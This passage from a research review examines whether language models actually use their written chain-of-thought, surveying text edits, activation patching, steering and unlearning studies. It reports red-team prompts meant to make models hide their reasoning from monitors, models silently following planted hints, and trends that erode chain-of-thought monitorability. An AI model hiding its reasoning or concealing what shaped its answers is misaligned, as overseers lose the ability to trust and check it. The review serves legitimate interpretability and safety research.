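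If the answer stays the same, the model may have added up the digits internally. Editing the text cannot control for that, though patching activations might. Macar and colleagues' repeated resampling does not fully solve the problem either, because it removes only restatements of the deleted idea. The digit sum is a different argument for the same conclusion, so it would pass their filter.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a possible backup of this kind. The researchers predicted that the model's final answer would depend on the steps at which the probability of that answer jumped. Their experiments contradicted this prediction. The researchers suggest that the text before the jump was already enough for the model to work out the same answer again.

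The definitions do not settle every case. When both lines about 87 are present, Halpern and Pearl's original approach can count each as a cause, because the answer would depend on either line if the other were absent. The simplified rule does not allow that contingency, because both lines were in fact present, so it counts only the two together as a cause. Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that the two main theories in this tradition both violate a principle that any such theory should satisfy. Halpern and Pearl also stress that a verdict holds only relative to a chosen set of variables, so dividing written reasoning into sentences rather than paragraphs can change which step counts as a cause.

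### Necessity and sufficiency

A step is necessary if the answer changes without it, and sufficient if it produces the answer without the other steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) measured both in 16 models by deleting each sentence of the reasoning in turn, then showing each sentence alone. On school maths problems, deleting a sentence changed o4-mini's answer 88% of the time, and a single sentence recovered the answer 2% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 9% and 80%.

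Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like GPT-5.4's decorative. Redundancy could also explain why each step is sufficient and none is necessary, but they reject this explanation with a calculation. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to its answer, deleting a step disrupts at most 1/k of them, so necessity can be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity on film-review sentiment was 0.1%, which would require at least 1,000 routes.

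The argument is flawed because disrupting a route does not necessarily change the answer. With the two lines about 87, deleting either line disrupts half of the routes but never changes the answer. Two routes are therefore enough to reduce necessity to zero, so the 0.1% does not rule out redundancy.

High sufficiency is just as ambiguous, because the question stays in the prompt. A model that can judge "very, very slow" from the review itself will give the right answer after any sentence of its reasoning, or after none. The test therefore needs a comparison with no reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty made one. In their most striking case, Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the maths problems with reasoning and 2% without, although deleting any one sentence changed only 1% of its answers. They conclude that the structure of the reasoning helped but its content didn't. However, without reasoning the same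 model scored 3% on the sentiment task, where guessing between the two options would score about 50%. They tried three prompt formats to rule out a formatting problem, but a score that far below chance still suggests that something other than reasoning ability was at fault.

### Decorative steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, combine necessity and sufficiency in a True-Thinking Score. They alter a step by adding or subtracting up to 3 from its numbers (or delete it if it has none), then make the model answer immediately. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

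TTS(s) = ½ ( |p(y | C, s) − p(y | C, s′)| + |p(y | C′, s) − p(y | C′, s′)| )

Here y is the answer the model gives after its full reasoning, C is the earlier text, s is the step, and s′ and C′ are the altered versions. Suppose altering the step lowers the probability of y from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier text is intact, but from 0.60 to 0.20 when the earlier text is also altered. The score is ½ (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21. A test of necessity alone would record only the 0.02 drop, so it wouldn't show that the step can support the answer when the earlier text is altered.

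Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. Decorative steps made up nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on MATH, a set of competition problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most were calculations, but some were checks. In one check, a model that had already found a length of 4.14 inches wrote "Wait", recalculated it to more decimal places and got 4.14 again.

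The score accounts for some redundancy, but a low value still has several possible explanations. The altered versions leave the question unchanged, so a step that repeats information from the question can score near zero even if the model reads the step. A step that only becomes useful later can also score near zero, because the model has to answer before it reaches the point where it would use the step. For example, defining x as the side of a triangle rarely reveals the final answer by itself, even if the solution needs it. Bogdan and colleagues identified this weakness of forced answers, and it may be one reason why later steps tended to score higher. Steps can also score low after what Scalena and colleagues call the commitment boundary, because the model's confidence may by then be too high for any small change to register.

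Zhao and colleagues also removed many steps at once, which is a better check for redundancy. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps, the model kept most of its accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps reduced accuracy quickly. If the low-scoring steps had mainly been backups for one another, removing so many together should have reduced accuracy more. But the remaining steps may include results that the model reached using the deleted ones. The experiment therefore shows that the model can answer without the low-scoring steps once the others exist, but not that it could have written the others without them. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as approximate and say it may miss some causal pathways.

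### Corrupting a step and deleting the rest

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also examine internal states, but their main measure is behavioural. They corrupt one step, delete everything after it and record how the model's output changes:

NLDD = 100 × (m_clean − m_corrupt) / |m_clean|

The margin m is the difference between the model's raw score for the correct answer and its score for the best alternative. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. (The paper first divides both margins by a constant for each model to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out.)

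They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples of each task. On school maths, the average was about 96 for both DeepSeek-Coder and Llama-3.1 and 61 for Gemma-2. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems about invented creatures, it was 84 for DeepSeek-Coder, 21 for Llama-3.1 and −52 for Gemma-2. Gemma-2 still answered 99% of the PrOntoQA problems correctly.

Ye and colleagues interpret Gemma-2's negative score as a sign that its reasoning is a post-hoc rationalisation. But a large negative score means that the edit made the model much more confident in the correct answer, so the edit had a large effect. Some edits may have supported that answer. One sample question asks whether Sam, who is a zumpus, is a wumpus, and the correct answer is "false". A sample edit from the same task changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", which would imply that Sam is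 not a wumpus. The other two models had positive scores, so if they saw similar edits, this can't be the whole explanation.

The "decay" in the title refers to a reasoning horizon, the step at which corruption has the largest average effect. Ye and colleagues place it 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning and say that later steps contribute little or do harm. Their table shows a wider range, from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16. On PrOntoQA, the largest effect came at the last step for two of the three models, so the claim about later steps cannot apply to those two results.

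As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a low score at step 5 may mean that the model relied little on step 5, or that steps 1 to 4 were already enough to reach the answer. The design also mixes the effect of the error with the effect of losing the later text. Cutting the reasoning at the same point but leaving step 5 correct would separate the two.

### Choices to report with a step score

A score for a reasoning step's importance means little unless the evaluator states what replaced the step, because models can react to unnatural-looking edits. If the evaluator filtered the replacements, the filter also matters because it determines what counts as a different step.

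The evaluator should say whether they kept the text after the tested step, had the model regenerate it or left it out, because this determines what the score measures. If some steps may be redundant, the evaluator should also delete related steps together and report the result with no steps at all.

The number of samples limits how small an effect the test can detect. With 100 runs in each condition and answers split about evenly, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points. If only ten resampled sentences pass the filter, the margin exceeds 30 points. Detecting a 5-point difference takes nearly 800 runs per condition. Testing all 144 sentences of a typical solution at the 5% level would flag about seven by chance if none had any effect. Results from one piece of reasoning apply only to that piece, however many continuations an evaluator draws from it. Bogdan and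 colleagues' conclusions about planning rest on thousands of runs but only ten problems.

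## Making written reasoning the only route to the answer

Scores for single steps are hard to interpret because a model may reach its answer another way, through other steps or straight from the question. An evaluator can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing problems that the model can't solve without writing. Such problems allow the strongest purely behavioural argument for causal use. If the model reliably fails when it has to answer at once and reliably succeeds when it can reason first, something in the written tokens must help carry the computation.

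The argument rests on Korbak and colleagues' point that a model can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in a single forward pass. Comparing a model's accuracy with and without written reasoning shows whether it can solve a particular kind of problem unaided.

### Measuring accuracy without reasoning

The comparison needs a third condition, in which filler text replaces the reasoning. Each extra token gives the model another set of activations to compute, and later tokens can draw on them, so a longer text allows more computation even if it is meaningless. Lanham and colleagues found that rows of dots didn't help their model in 2023, but other models may differ. The filler has to be as long as the reasoning it replaces, as *CRoS* (2026) specifies in describing the test. Suppose the results are:

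| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer at once | 4% |
| Filler, then answer | 9% |
| Own reasoning, then answer | 92% |

Extra computing time could account for the 5-point gain from filler dots. The other 83 points depend on which tokens the model wrote. Dots also differ from reasoning in style, so an evaluator might add a condition that uses reasoning from a different problem. However, that reasoning could mislead the model and lower its score.

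The question, answer format and scoring should be the same throughout, and the model needs a fair chance to answer without reasoning. In Basu and Chakraborty's experiment, Kimi-K2.5 scored 3% in this condition on a two-option task, far below chance. Including some very easy problems would show whether a model is failing because of the format.

Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, measured the gap for 11 models, using hints that encoded the letter of a multiple-choice option as a sum, a logic puzzle or some other small problem:

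decode-necessity = accuracy with reasoning − accuracy when answering at once

Some models, notably gpt-oss-120b and OLMo-3-32B, often gave no answer when they had to respond immediately. Counting these runs as errors makes the reasoning look more necessary. On one task, Gemini 3.5 Flash instead often ran out of tokens while reasoning, and the gap became negative. Dhoot's main results leave out unanswered runs. The two ways of counting broadly agree, but readers need to see both.

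A problem's apparent difficulty is a poor guide to whether a model needs to write out its reasoning. One type of hint required finding the remainder when a product such as 42,098 × 4,657 is divided by 4. Most of the models needed written reasoning for this, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. The remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number, so a model can find it without the multi-digit multiplication that Dhoot takes it to be doing internally. Here 98 leaves a remainder of 2 and 57 leaves 1, so the answer is 2. A model that knows this shortcut has very little to work out, which may be why accuracy without written reasoning hardly changed as the numbers got longer.

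### METR's harder clues

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, applied the argument to cue tests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The paper began with a test from Anthropic, in which a model that fails a question gets it right once the prompt contains a clue. The researchers first checked how often a wrong answer becomes right without a clue. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 multiple-choice science questions, with no clue in either prompt. It got 52 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those (31%) correctly the second time.

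To make lucky answers unlikely, the researchers switched to 199 hard maths problems with whole-number answers. For each model, they kept only the problems it failed in all ten attempts. They then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as a note in a program's change log that gave the answer as the length of a Latin sentence plus 4,002.

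For each clue, METR estimated the "no-CoT credence", the probability that the model gives the clue's answer without reasoning. The researchers showed the model 100 variations of the clue, with different answers, and told it to reply with the number alone. If the credence was 1% or less, they classed the clue as requiring written reasoning. They dropped any clue that the model decoded less than 95% of the time with reasoning. This was a generous test of unaided ability, because the prompt made clear that the model was looking at a clue and included no maths problem to distract it. In the main experiment, the model had to handle the clue and a maths problem together.

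Models usually ignored the clues and tried to solve the problem, so METR wrote a prompt that pushed them hard to use the clues. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, the researchers found three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Those three are uncertain because the model may have solved the maths problem itself.

The result depends on METR's looser standard, which passed a run if the reasoning either contained every major step in decoding the clue or acknowledged the clue. On the stricter standard, which accepts only an acknowledgement, models were unreliable even with hard clues. In one of METR's invented illustrations, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This passes the looser standard and fails the stricter one, because the model has to write out the calculation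 to reach the answer but can do so without saying where the numbers came from.

The count of three may also be a little low. A second model, o3, judged the runs, and the researchers read only the ones it marked as unfaithful, so they would have missed any it wrongly passed. This probably wouldn't change the overall result much. The accuracy comparison alone could not rule out a benefit from extra tokens of any kind, but the decoding steps in the transcripts make that explanation unlikely.

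METR also tried to make the models hide their reasoning. Expert prompters from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, spent 119 hours trying, and METR and Gray Swan also ran a public competition. Their prompts often produced reasoning that failed the looser standard on easy clues, but not on hard ones. One prompt told the model to talk like a caveman and feel its answers from trees and stars. The model worked out that 56,892 leaves a remainder of 92 when divided by 100, then wrote that it had counted 92 stars. METR does not take the failure on hard clues as proof that the models couldn't hide their reasoning, because developers train models to adjust their answers to a prompt more precisely than their reasoning.

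In a separate test, o3 received the maths problem and the model's reasoning and output, but not the prompt or any clue in it, and had to judge whether the model had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used one and 96.2% of those that didn't. It still identified about 99% of the runs that used clues the models could always read without reasoning. A model's reasoning and output can therefore reveal that it used a clue even if it doesn't mention the clue, for example when it gives the answer to a very hard problem without a solution. But the runs without clues used easier problems and different prompts, so o3 may have relied partly on those differences.

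### Why easy cues can still go unmentioned

METR's result is compatible with the low admission rates in earlier cue tests. The three types of clue METR took from Anthropic's test put the answer in a metadata tag, a grading function or a professor's opinion. Every model could read all three without reasoning. Copying "A" from a tag requires no written reasoning, so the tag can determine the answer without appearing in the model's explanation.

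Dhoot's main experiment, which repeats one by Emmons and colleagues on Gemini models, shows a similar contrast. Models silently chose the option in a simple hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose it with no hint. For hints that required calculation, the largest increase was 5 points. This is weaker evidence than METR's because the hints pointed to wrong answers on questions the models could usually get right, so a model could have ignored a hint that was tedious to decode. Dhoot says the experiment can't distinguish inability to use a hard hint from reluctance to use it.

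A written calculation also doesn't show that the model needed to write it. In Dhoot's tests with coded hints, models that followed a hint omitted the decoding in at most 30% of runs on any task, even when they could decode the hint without writing. How often they omitted it had little or no relation to decode-necessity. Models evidently write out much work that they could do internally. Dhoot suspects that their training encourages this, in which case different training could end it.

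### What the argument leaves open

A result showing that written reasoning is necessary applies to a class of problems as a whole. In the invented table, the model gets 9% right with filler and 92% with its own reasoning, so up to 9 of every 92 correct answers might have been correct anyway, and the accuracies don't show which ones. It helps to test each problem many times without reasoning, as METR did with its clues, but a model that fails a problem 100 times in a row could still have a success rate of almost 3% on it.

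The argument also treats the reasoning as a whole. A page of text may be necessary because of a single line, and the accuracies would be the same whichever line it was. To find that line, an evaluator still has to edit the text. Edits are more informative on these problems because a model that must answer immediately after an edit can't recalculate the whole solution from the question, so a backup route is less likely to hide the edit's effect.

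Finally, the useful tokens may not mean what they appear to mean. The Catalan program that adds 10 to every number needs its written list, but a reader would misread each entry. A language model that wrote in such a code would show the same gap in accuracy as one that wrote plainly. Dhoot points out that the experiments with coded hints do not test for this. METR's transcripts provide some evidence against it, because the judge could follow the decoding in nearly every run, but this evidence covers only arithmetic and short puzzles in the models METR tested.

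### Restricting what each step can see

A developer can block a model's other routes to the answer instead of looking for problems that force it to use its text. *Causal Chain of Thought* (Gjoreski, 2026) does this with a method called CausalCoT, which breaks a problem into small sub-questions and arranges them in a graph that shows which answers each one depends on. The model then answers each sub-question in a separate context that contains only the results that sub-question directly depends on.

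Suppose someone buys three tickets at 16 dollars each and has a voucher for 5 dollars. In one context, the model calculates 3 × 16 and gets 48. In a second context, it is given only the 48 and an instruction to subtract 5. If an experimenter changes the 48 to 58, the model should answer 53, because it no longer has the ticket price it would need to recover the right total. In ordinary reasoning, the price would still be in the context.

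On several reasoning benchmarks, CausalCoT made answers more sensitive to changes in the intermediate steps than the strongest competing method did, by 12 percentage points on average and by up to 21. Gjoreski reports that accuracy remained competitive and that correcting one step changed the later ones predictably.

This is good evidence about the restricted system. It doesn't show how the same model would have answered if given the whole problem, because the restriction removes a shortcut it might have used. A hospital that wants reasoning it can check could adopt the restricted system and rely on its steps. But an auditor who wants to know why an unrestricted model rejected a loan application last week can't rerun the case in separate contexts and treat the new steps as the original reasons, because the two systems may reach the same decision in different ways.

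Isolating sub-questions can also leave other routes to the answer. Whatever splits up the problem has to see all of it, so it could put part of the solution into the wording of a sub-question. The model may also answer a factual sub-question from memory and ignore the text it receives.

*CASE* (2026) masks attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, so that the answer can't draw directly on the instruction. The paper also considers deleting the instruction before the model answers, but this would change the activations at the reasoning tokens, which the model computed with access to the instruction. Masking preserves those activations, and it gave better accuracy and faithfulness in the paper's tests.

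However, those activations can contain information from the instruction that the written words do not. An answer that uses them may therefore still depend on the instruction in a way no reader could see. Deletion prevents this by making the words the only source, but it departs further from the original model. *CASE* also trains the model to give the same answer when the instruction changes and the reasoning stays fixed, so its results apply to a model that has been retrained as well as restricted.

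### Fewer problems require writing

The range of problems that require written reasoning differs between models and is narrowing. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how training and design affect what models can do without a chain of thought. They found that this ability improves as the perplexity of the base model falls. A base model is one that has learned to predict text but has not yet had further training as an assistant or reasoner. Perplexity measures how poorly it predicts:

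perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

Here t₁ to t_N are the tokens of a test text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity for reasons unrelated to monitoring, so ordinary progress in training also reduces the model's need to write out its reasoning.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with more ability to work without written reasoning. A correlation across models can't separate perplexity from other things that improve along with it, such as size. But for an evaluator who needs to know whether last year's hard problems are still hard enough, the trend matters more than its cause.

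Pachocki and colleagues say that some changes in architecture have the same effect. One candidate is the looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token and so can perform more steps in sequence. draganover cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has this design. In September 2026 the trade publication The Stack reported OpenAI's finding that Astra more often writes short or nearly empty reasoning, which leaves out evidence that a monitor needs. OpenAI linked the shift to the model's ability to do tasks without writing out its reasoning, but was confident that architectural changes had not caused it. If Astra is looped, these two statements are hard to reconcile, because the loops could be one source of that ability.

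Pachocki and colleagues also measured controllability, or how far a model can shape its chain of thought when asked. They call this and their other measure imperfect proxies for how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning. Even so, greater controllability, which can result from reinforcement learning or training on text from other models, would weaken METR's finding even on problems that require written reasoning, because METR's prompters worked with models whose chains of thought were hard to control.

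## Intervening on the model's internal activations

Text edits can show how a model responds to altered reasoning, but they can't always show what it did with the original. Suppose two models are asked for the total price of three 16-dollar tickets, with a voucher that takes 5 dollars off the total. Both write "3 × 16 = 48" and answer 43. The first model checks the written number against the prompt and, if it is right, subtracts 5 from it. If the number is wrong or missing, the model multiplies 3 by 16 again. The second model ignores the written line and always multiplies again. Both models therefore still answer 43 when the line is changed or deleted.

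If an experimenter changes the 48 to 60 or deletes it, both models still answer 43. If the experimenter changes the ticket price in the prompt, both give the right total for the new price. No text edit can distinguish the two models, although only the first used the written 48. To distinguish them, the experimenter has to wait until the first model's check has passed, then edit its activations to change what it has read.

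### How activation patching works

As a model processes a token, each layer adds its results to a running set of numbers for that token, called the residual stream. Later tokens can draw on these numbers at every layer. Activation patching copies them from one run into another. With the tickets, an experimenter would:

1. Run the model on an altered prompt in which tickets cost 20 dollars, so that it writes "3 × 20 = 60", and save the activations at "60" at one layer.
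2. Run it on the original prompt as far as "48", and replace the activations at that token and layer with the saved ones.
3. Let it continue, and record the answer.
4. Repeat the run with the saved activations at a random position, as a control.

The text reads 48 throughout. If the patch comes at a layer after the check, the first model should answer 55 and the second should still answer 43.

Many patching studies record only whether the answer changes or becomes less probable. This is weak evidence about a particular step, because activations from another run can disrupt a model in many ways. If the model subtracts 5 from the patched result, it should answer 55. An answer of 31 would show only that the patch disrupted the model.

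Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a simple case in which researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal concept of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, as predicted. The intermediate step, identifying the state, was internal in this case, but the same design can test a step that the model has written down.

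### Patching a written step

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tests written steps with chains of two to six lookups. The prompts list facts about invented names, so a model can't answer from memory. Suppose the facts are that Tolvek's guide is Marn, Marn's rival is Quessit and Dulpo's rival is Hendra, and the model is asked for the rival of Tolvek's guide. It writes "Marn" as step 1 and "Quessit" as step 2.

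In the altered prompt, Tolvek's guide is Dulpo. The experimenter copies the activations at "Dulpo" from the altered run into the original run at "Marn". The model should now answer Hendra if it uses its written first step, but still answer Quessit if it goes back to the fact about Tolvek.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used only runs in which the model had answered correctly in the required format, which left 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B. Its results were:

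| Intervention | Answers that changed to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Patch the written step at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Put the same activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt and let the model write all its reasoning again | 83% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |
| Edit the step's text, delete what follows and let the model continue | 88.2% |

This is strong evidence that Qwen3-4B usually used the content of its written steps on these problems. General disruption would rarely produce the predicted name, and the same activations had much less effect elsewhere in the text.

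Patches worked best in the early and middle layers and had no effect by layer 20 of 36. Later tokens had probably already used information from the step at earlier layers, so a change further up came too late. A failed patch at a late layer therefore doesn't show that the model didn't use the step.

The researchers also compared patching and text editing on the same steps. Text editing alone produced the predicted answer for 111 steps, and patching alone did so for 14. The published rates imply the other two cells:

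| | Text edit gave the predicted answer | Text edit did not |
|---|---|---|
| Patch gave the predicted answer | about 640 | 14 |
| Patch did not | 111 | about 86 |

In the 125 cases where only one method succeeded, the split was 111 to 14. That is far too uneven to be chance, since two equally successful methods would split the cases roughly in half. The gap between the two success rates was 20.2 percentage points on two-step chains and 6.6 points on six-step chains.

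### Do text edits overstate causal use?

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much answers depend on written steps, especially on easy problems, and that evaluators should treat text-based scores as upper bounds. Text edits and patching do give different results, but the difference may be due more to patching than to text edits.

Patching the facts in the prompt produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time, even though the model must have used those facts, since the names were invented and it had answered correctly. If patches to written steps fail equally often for technical reasons, the model may have used about 93% of its steps (76.9 divided by 83), which is more than the text edits suggest. (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane put this ratio at about 96%, which doesn't match their published rates.) The correction is rough, because patches to steps and to facts may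 fail for different reasons, but it is large enough to remove the whole gap between the patching and text-edit results.

The results by chain length also fit this explanation. Patching succeeded between 75% and 79% of the time at every length, so the gap narrowed because text edits succeeded less often. Their success rate must have fallen from at least 95% on two-step chains to between 82% and 86% on six-step chains. If the model nearly always used its steps and a fixed share of patches failed, we would expect the patching rate to stay just below its ceiling, as it did. The claim that text edits mislead most on easy problems holds only if the patching rate is the true rate at which the model uses its steps.

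The two interventions also differ in which layers they change. A text edit changes the word at every layer, while a patch at layer 8 leaves the original word in place at the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. Patching a token at the bottom of the model amounts to replacing the word, so earlier patches are more like text edits. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane acknowledge this and use layer 8 as their main result for that reason, although the rate at layer 4 was slightly higher, at 78.3%.

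They also suggest that the model may simply be rereading a transcript that the text edit has made inconsistent. But rereading is one way reasoning text can cause an answer, so it counts as causal use for the claim about the text.

In another setting, text edits had less effect than patches. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B as it added pairs of three-digit numbers one digit at a time. In one example, they changed "511 + 30" to "611 + 30" and checked whether the model wrote 641 next. Averaged across the steps they tested, such edits produced the altered result only 39.3% of the time.

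Kang and colleagues then patched one of the addition steps layer by layer. Patches between layers 5 and 19 mostly produced the altered result, while patches at earlier or later layers mostly left the original result unchanged. They propose that the model detects a wrong number in its early layers and then avoids relying on it, so a patch in the middle layers comes too late to be detected but early enough to affect the answer.

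They tested this idea by controlling the model's attention. After editing the text, they forced the model to use attention patterns from unedited runs, so that it could not shift attention away from the altered number. The model then followed the edit more often, as they had predicted. When they let it continue freely, it openly corrected the errors in 73% of the 60 continuations they read, which showed that it could detect them.

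This resembles the first imaginary model, which uses a written result until someone tampers with it. A low score from text editing can therefore underestimate how much a model uses its reasoning when nobody has edited that reasoning. Together, the two studies don't support treating text-based scores as a general upper or lower bound.

Sometimes the type of intervention makes little difference. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compared deleting a reasoning step, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it, and replacing its activations with an average over ten unrelated pieces of reasoning. The outcomes were highly correlated, which the researchers attribute to redundancy, since the model could often recover the answer from other steps. Agreement between a text edit and an internal intervention may therefore only mean that the model could recover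 the answer from other steps in both cases.

### Longer chains and harder tasks

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller model they tested, gave the predicted answer after 68% of patches on two-step chains but only 30% on six-step chains. They take this to mean that a weaker model's written steps become decorative as problems get harder.

Jia and Mu found an apparently opposite pattern when they inserted errors into Gemma-2-9B's written reasoning. The model ended with a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school maths, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects and 41% on hard reasoning tasks. The type of error does not explain the increase, because with only numerical errors the rate still rose from 3.9% on school maths to 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order across the three sets of tasks, while a distilled DeepSeek model followed fewer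 errors and showed no steady increase.

The two studies conflict partly because Jia and Mu count any wrong answer, whereas Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane count only the predicted one. If an intervention makes a struggling model give some other wrong answer, it raises the first score and lowers the second. This probably explains only some of the difference, because patches to written steps led to other wrong answers in at most 19% of cases.

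The increase Jia and Mu report is probably real, but smaller than their headline rates suggest. Human annotators checked a random sample and found that 24% of continuations on the hard reasoning tasks followed the error, compared with 44% according to the original labels. They found rates of 15% for exam questions and 0% for school maths.

### The CoT Mediation Index

Patching can also cover the whole of the reasoning at once. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, took a prompt that contained reasoning and replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a prompt without reasoning. They measured how far this lowered the log probability of a fixed answer, and called the drop Δ_cot. They did the same for an equal number of random tokens outside the reasoning, which gave Δ_ctrl. Any increase counted as a drop of zero.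 The index, which a later version of the work calls the CoT Mediation Index, is:

CMI = max(0, Δ_cot − Δ_ctrl) / (Δ_cot + Δ_ctrl)

If patching the reasoning lowers the answer's log probability by 3 and the control patch lowers it by 1, the index is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues interpret a score near 0 as bypass, meaning that the answer does not depend on the reasoning. But if both patches lowered the log probability by 3, the index would be 0 even though replacing the reasoning made the answer about 20 times less probable. The index compares the reasoning with other parts of the prompt, so readers need both drops to know how large the effect was.

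In a pilot with eight short problems and a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the index was 0 for both factual questions and as high as 0.56 for one logic problem. These scores deserve little weight, partly because the researchers wrote the reasoning and put it in the prompt, so the pilot doesn't show how the model uses reasoning it generates itself. They also averaged the index over all layers, which can hide a strong effect in a few of them. Two arithmetic problems, for example, averaged 0.08 and 0.125 but reached the maximum of 1 over some groups of layers.

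The scoring may also have gone wrong. In one problem, the reasoning concluded that (23 + 17) × 3 is 120, yet before any patching the model gave "120" a log probability of about −21, which is less than one in a billion. The published prompts already end with the answer, so the score may be the probability that the model would repeat it. Whatever the reason, a patch's small effect on such a low probability is weak evidence about what the model would normally answer.

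The later version, *Bypassing the Rationale*, covers several model families and again finds that the reasoning tends to have its effect within a narrow range of layers. Models trained for reasoning also tended to depend on their written reasoning more than larger models without that training did. This comparison is more useful than the pilot's individual scores.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, adding activations from a run with reasoning to a run without it. Chen, Plaat and van Stein used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler components, to find components associated with reasoning on school maths problems. They copied a small set of these into runs without reasoning. This made the answers significantly more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. The result shows that these components can help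 the larger model reach an answer, but not that the model depends on them when it writes its own reasoning.

### Decoding an answer before the reasoning begins

An answer that is already present in the activations before the model starts to reason suggests post-hoc reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such answers in five ordinary assistant models on four yes/no tasks. They recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning and averaged them separately for runs that ended in "yes" and in "no". The difference between the averages gives a direction:

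w = μ_yes − μ_no

To predict the answer to a new question, the researchers measured how closely the model's activations pointed in this direction. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for every model on spotting anachronisms and on judging whether an action was socially acceptable. It was between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic problems, where reasoning improved accuracy most.

Even when an answer can be predicted almost perfectly, the reasoning text can still affect it. On the anachronism task, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed only 2% to 14% of answers, but replacing it with reasoning that implied the opposite answer changed 52% to 78%. The models could evidently settle on an answer early and still change it when the text supported the opposite one.

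To test whether the early direction could affect the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of w to their activations at every token after the prompt. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. For every model and task, steering along w flipped more answers than the control did. But at high strengths the control also flipped about half of the answers, as random guessing would on a yes/no question.

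Some steered models made false claims to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated the facts correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged that same statement implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that in cases like the limes, steering affected the answer directly, not through the reasoning.

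That is probably right, but it doesn't show that an early decision caused the answer. The steering continued while the model was writing its answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering just before the answer. It is also unclear how much of the reasoning remained intact. Of the 200 cases they drew at random to check their automated judge, the judge had labelled 108 as containing both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

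The steering results did not carry over to GPT-OSS-20B. On the anachronism task, a probe predicted the model's answers with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering along w flipped barely more answers than the control. Jia and Mu found something similar in Gemma-2-9B. Their probes predicted fairly well whether the model would follow an inserted error, but steering along one probe direction did not change its behaviour at any strength they tried. Steering along eight directions at once changed its behaviour in about a quarter of the cases where it had followed the error. *ChainSearch* (2026) likewise warns that the direction that best predicts whether an answer will be correct may not be the best for steering.

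### Unlearning a step

If a reasoning step is deleted from a model's text, the model can often reconstruct it from what it learned in training. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to remove the step from the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

In one study, researchers had four small models reason through multiple-choice questions and split the reasoning into sentences. For each sentence, they trained a copy of the model to assign that sentence a lower probability. They targeted only content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, so that the copy would lose the information but could still write reasoning. They then asked the copy the same question and made it answer without reasoning. If unlearning any one sentence changed the answer, they counted the reasoning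 as faithful.

As a control, Tutek and colleagues tested each unlearned copy of the model on 20 other questions from the same dataset, and on average 95% to 99% of answers stayed the same. Scores on a general-knowledge exam barely changed. Unlearning changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. In 12 of the 16 model-dataset combinations, it changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake into the text did. Tutek and colleagues suggest that text edits may underestimate faithfulness, whereas Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate it.

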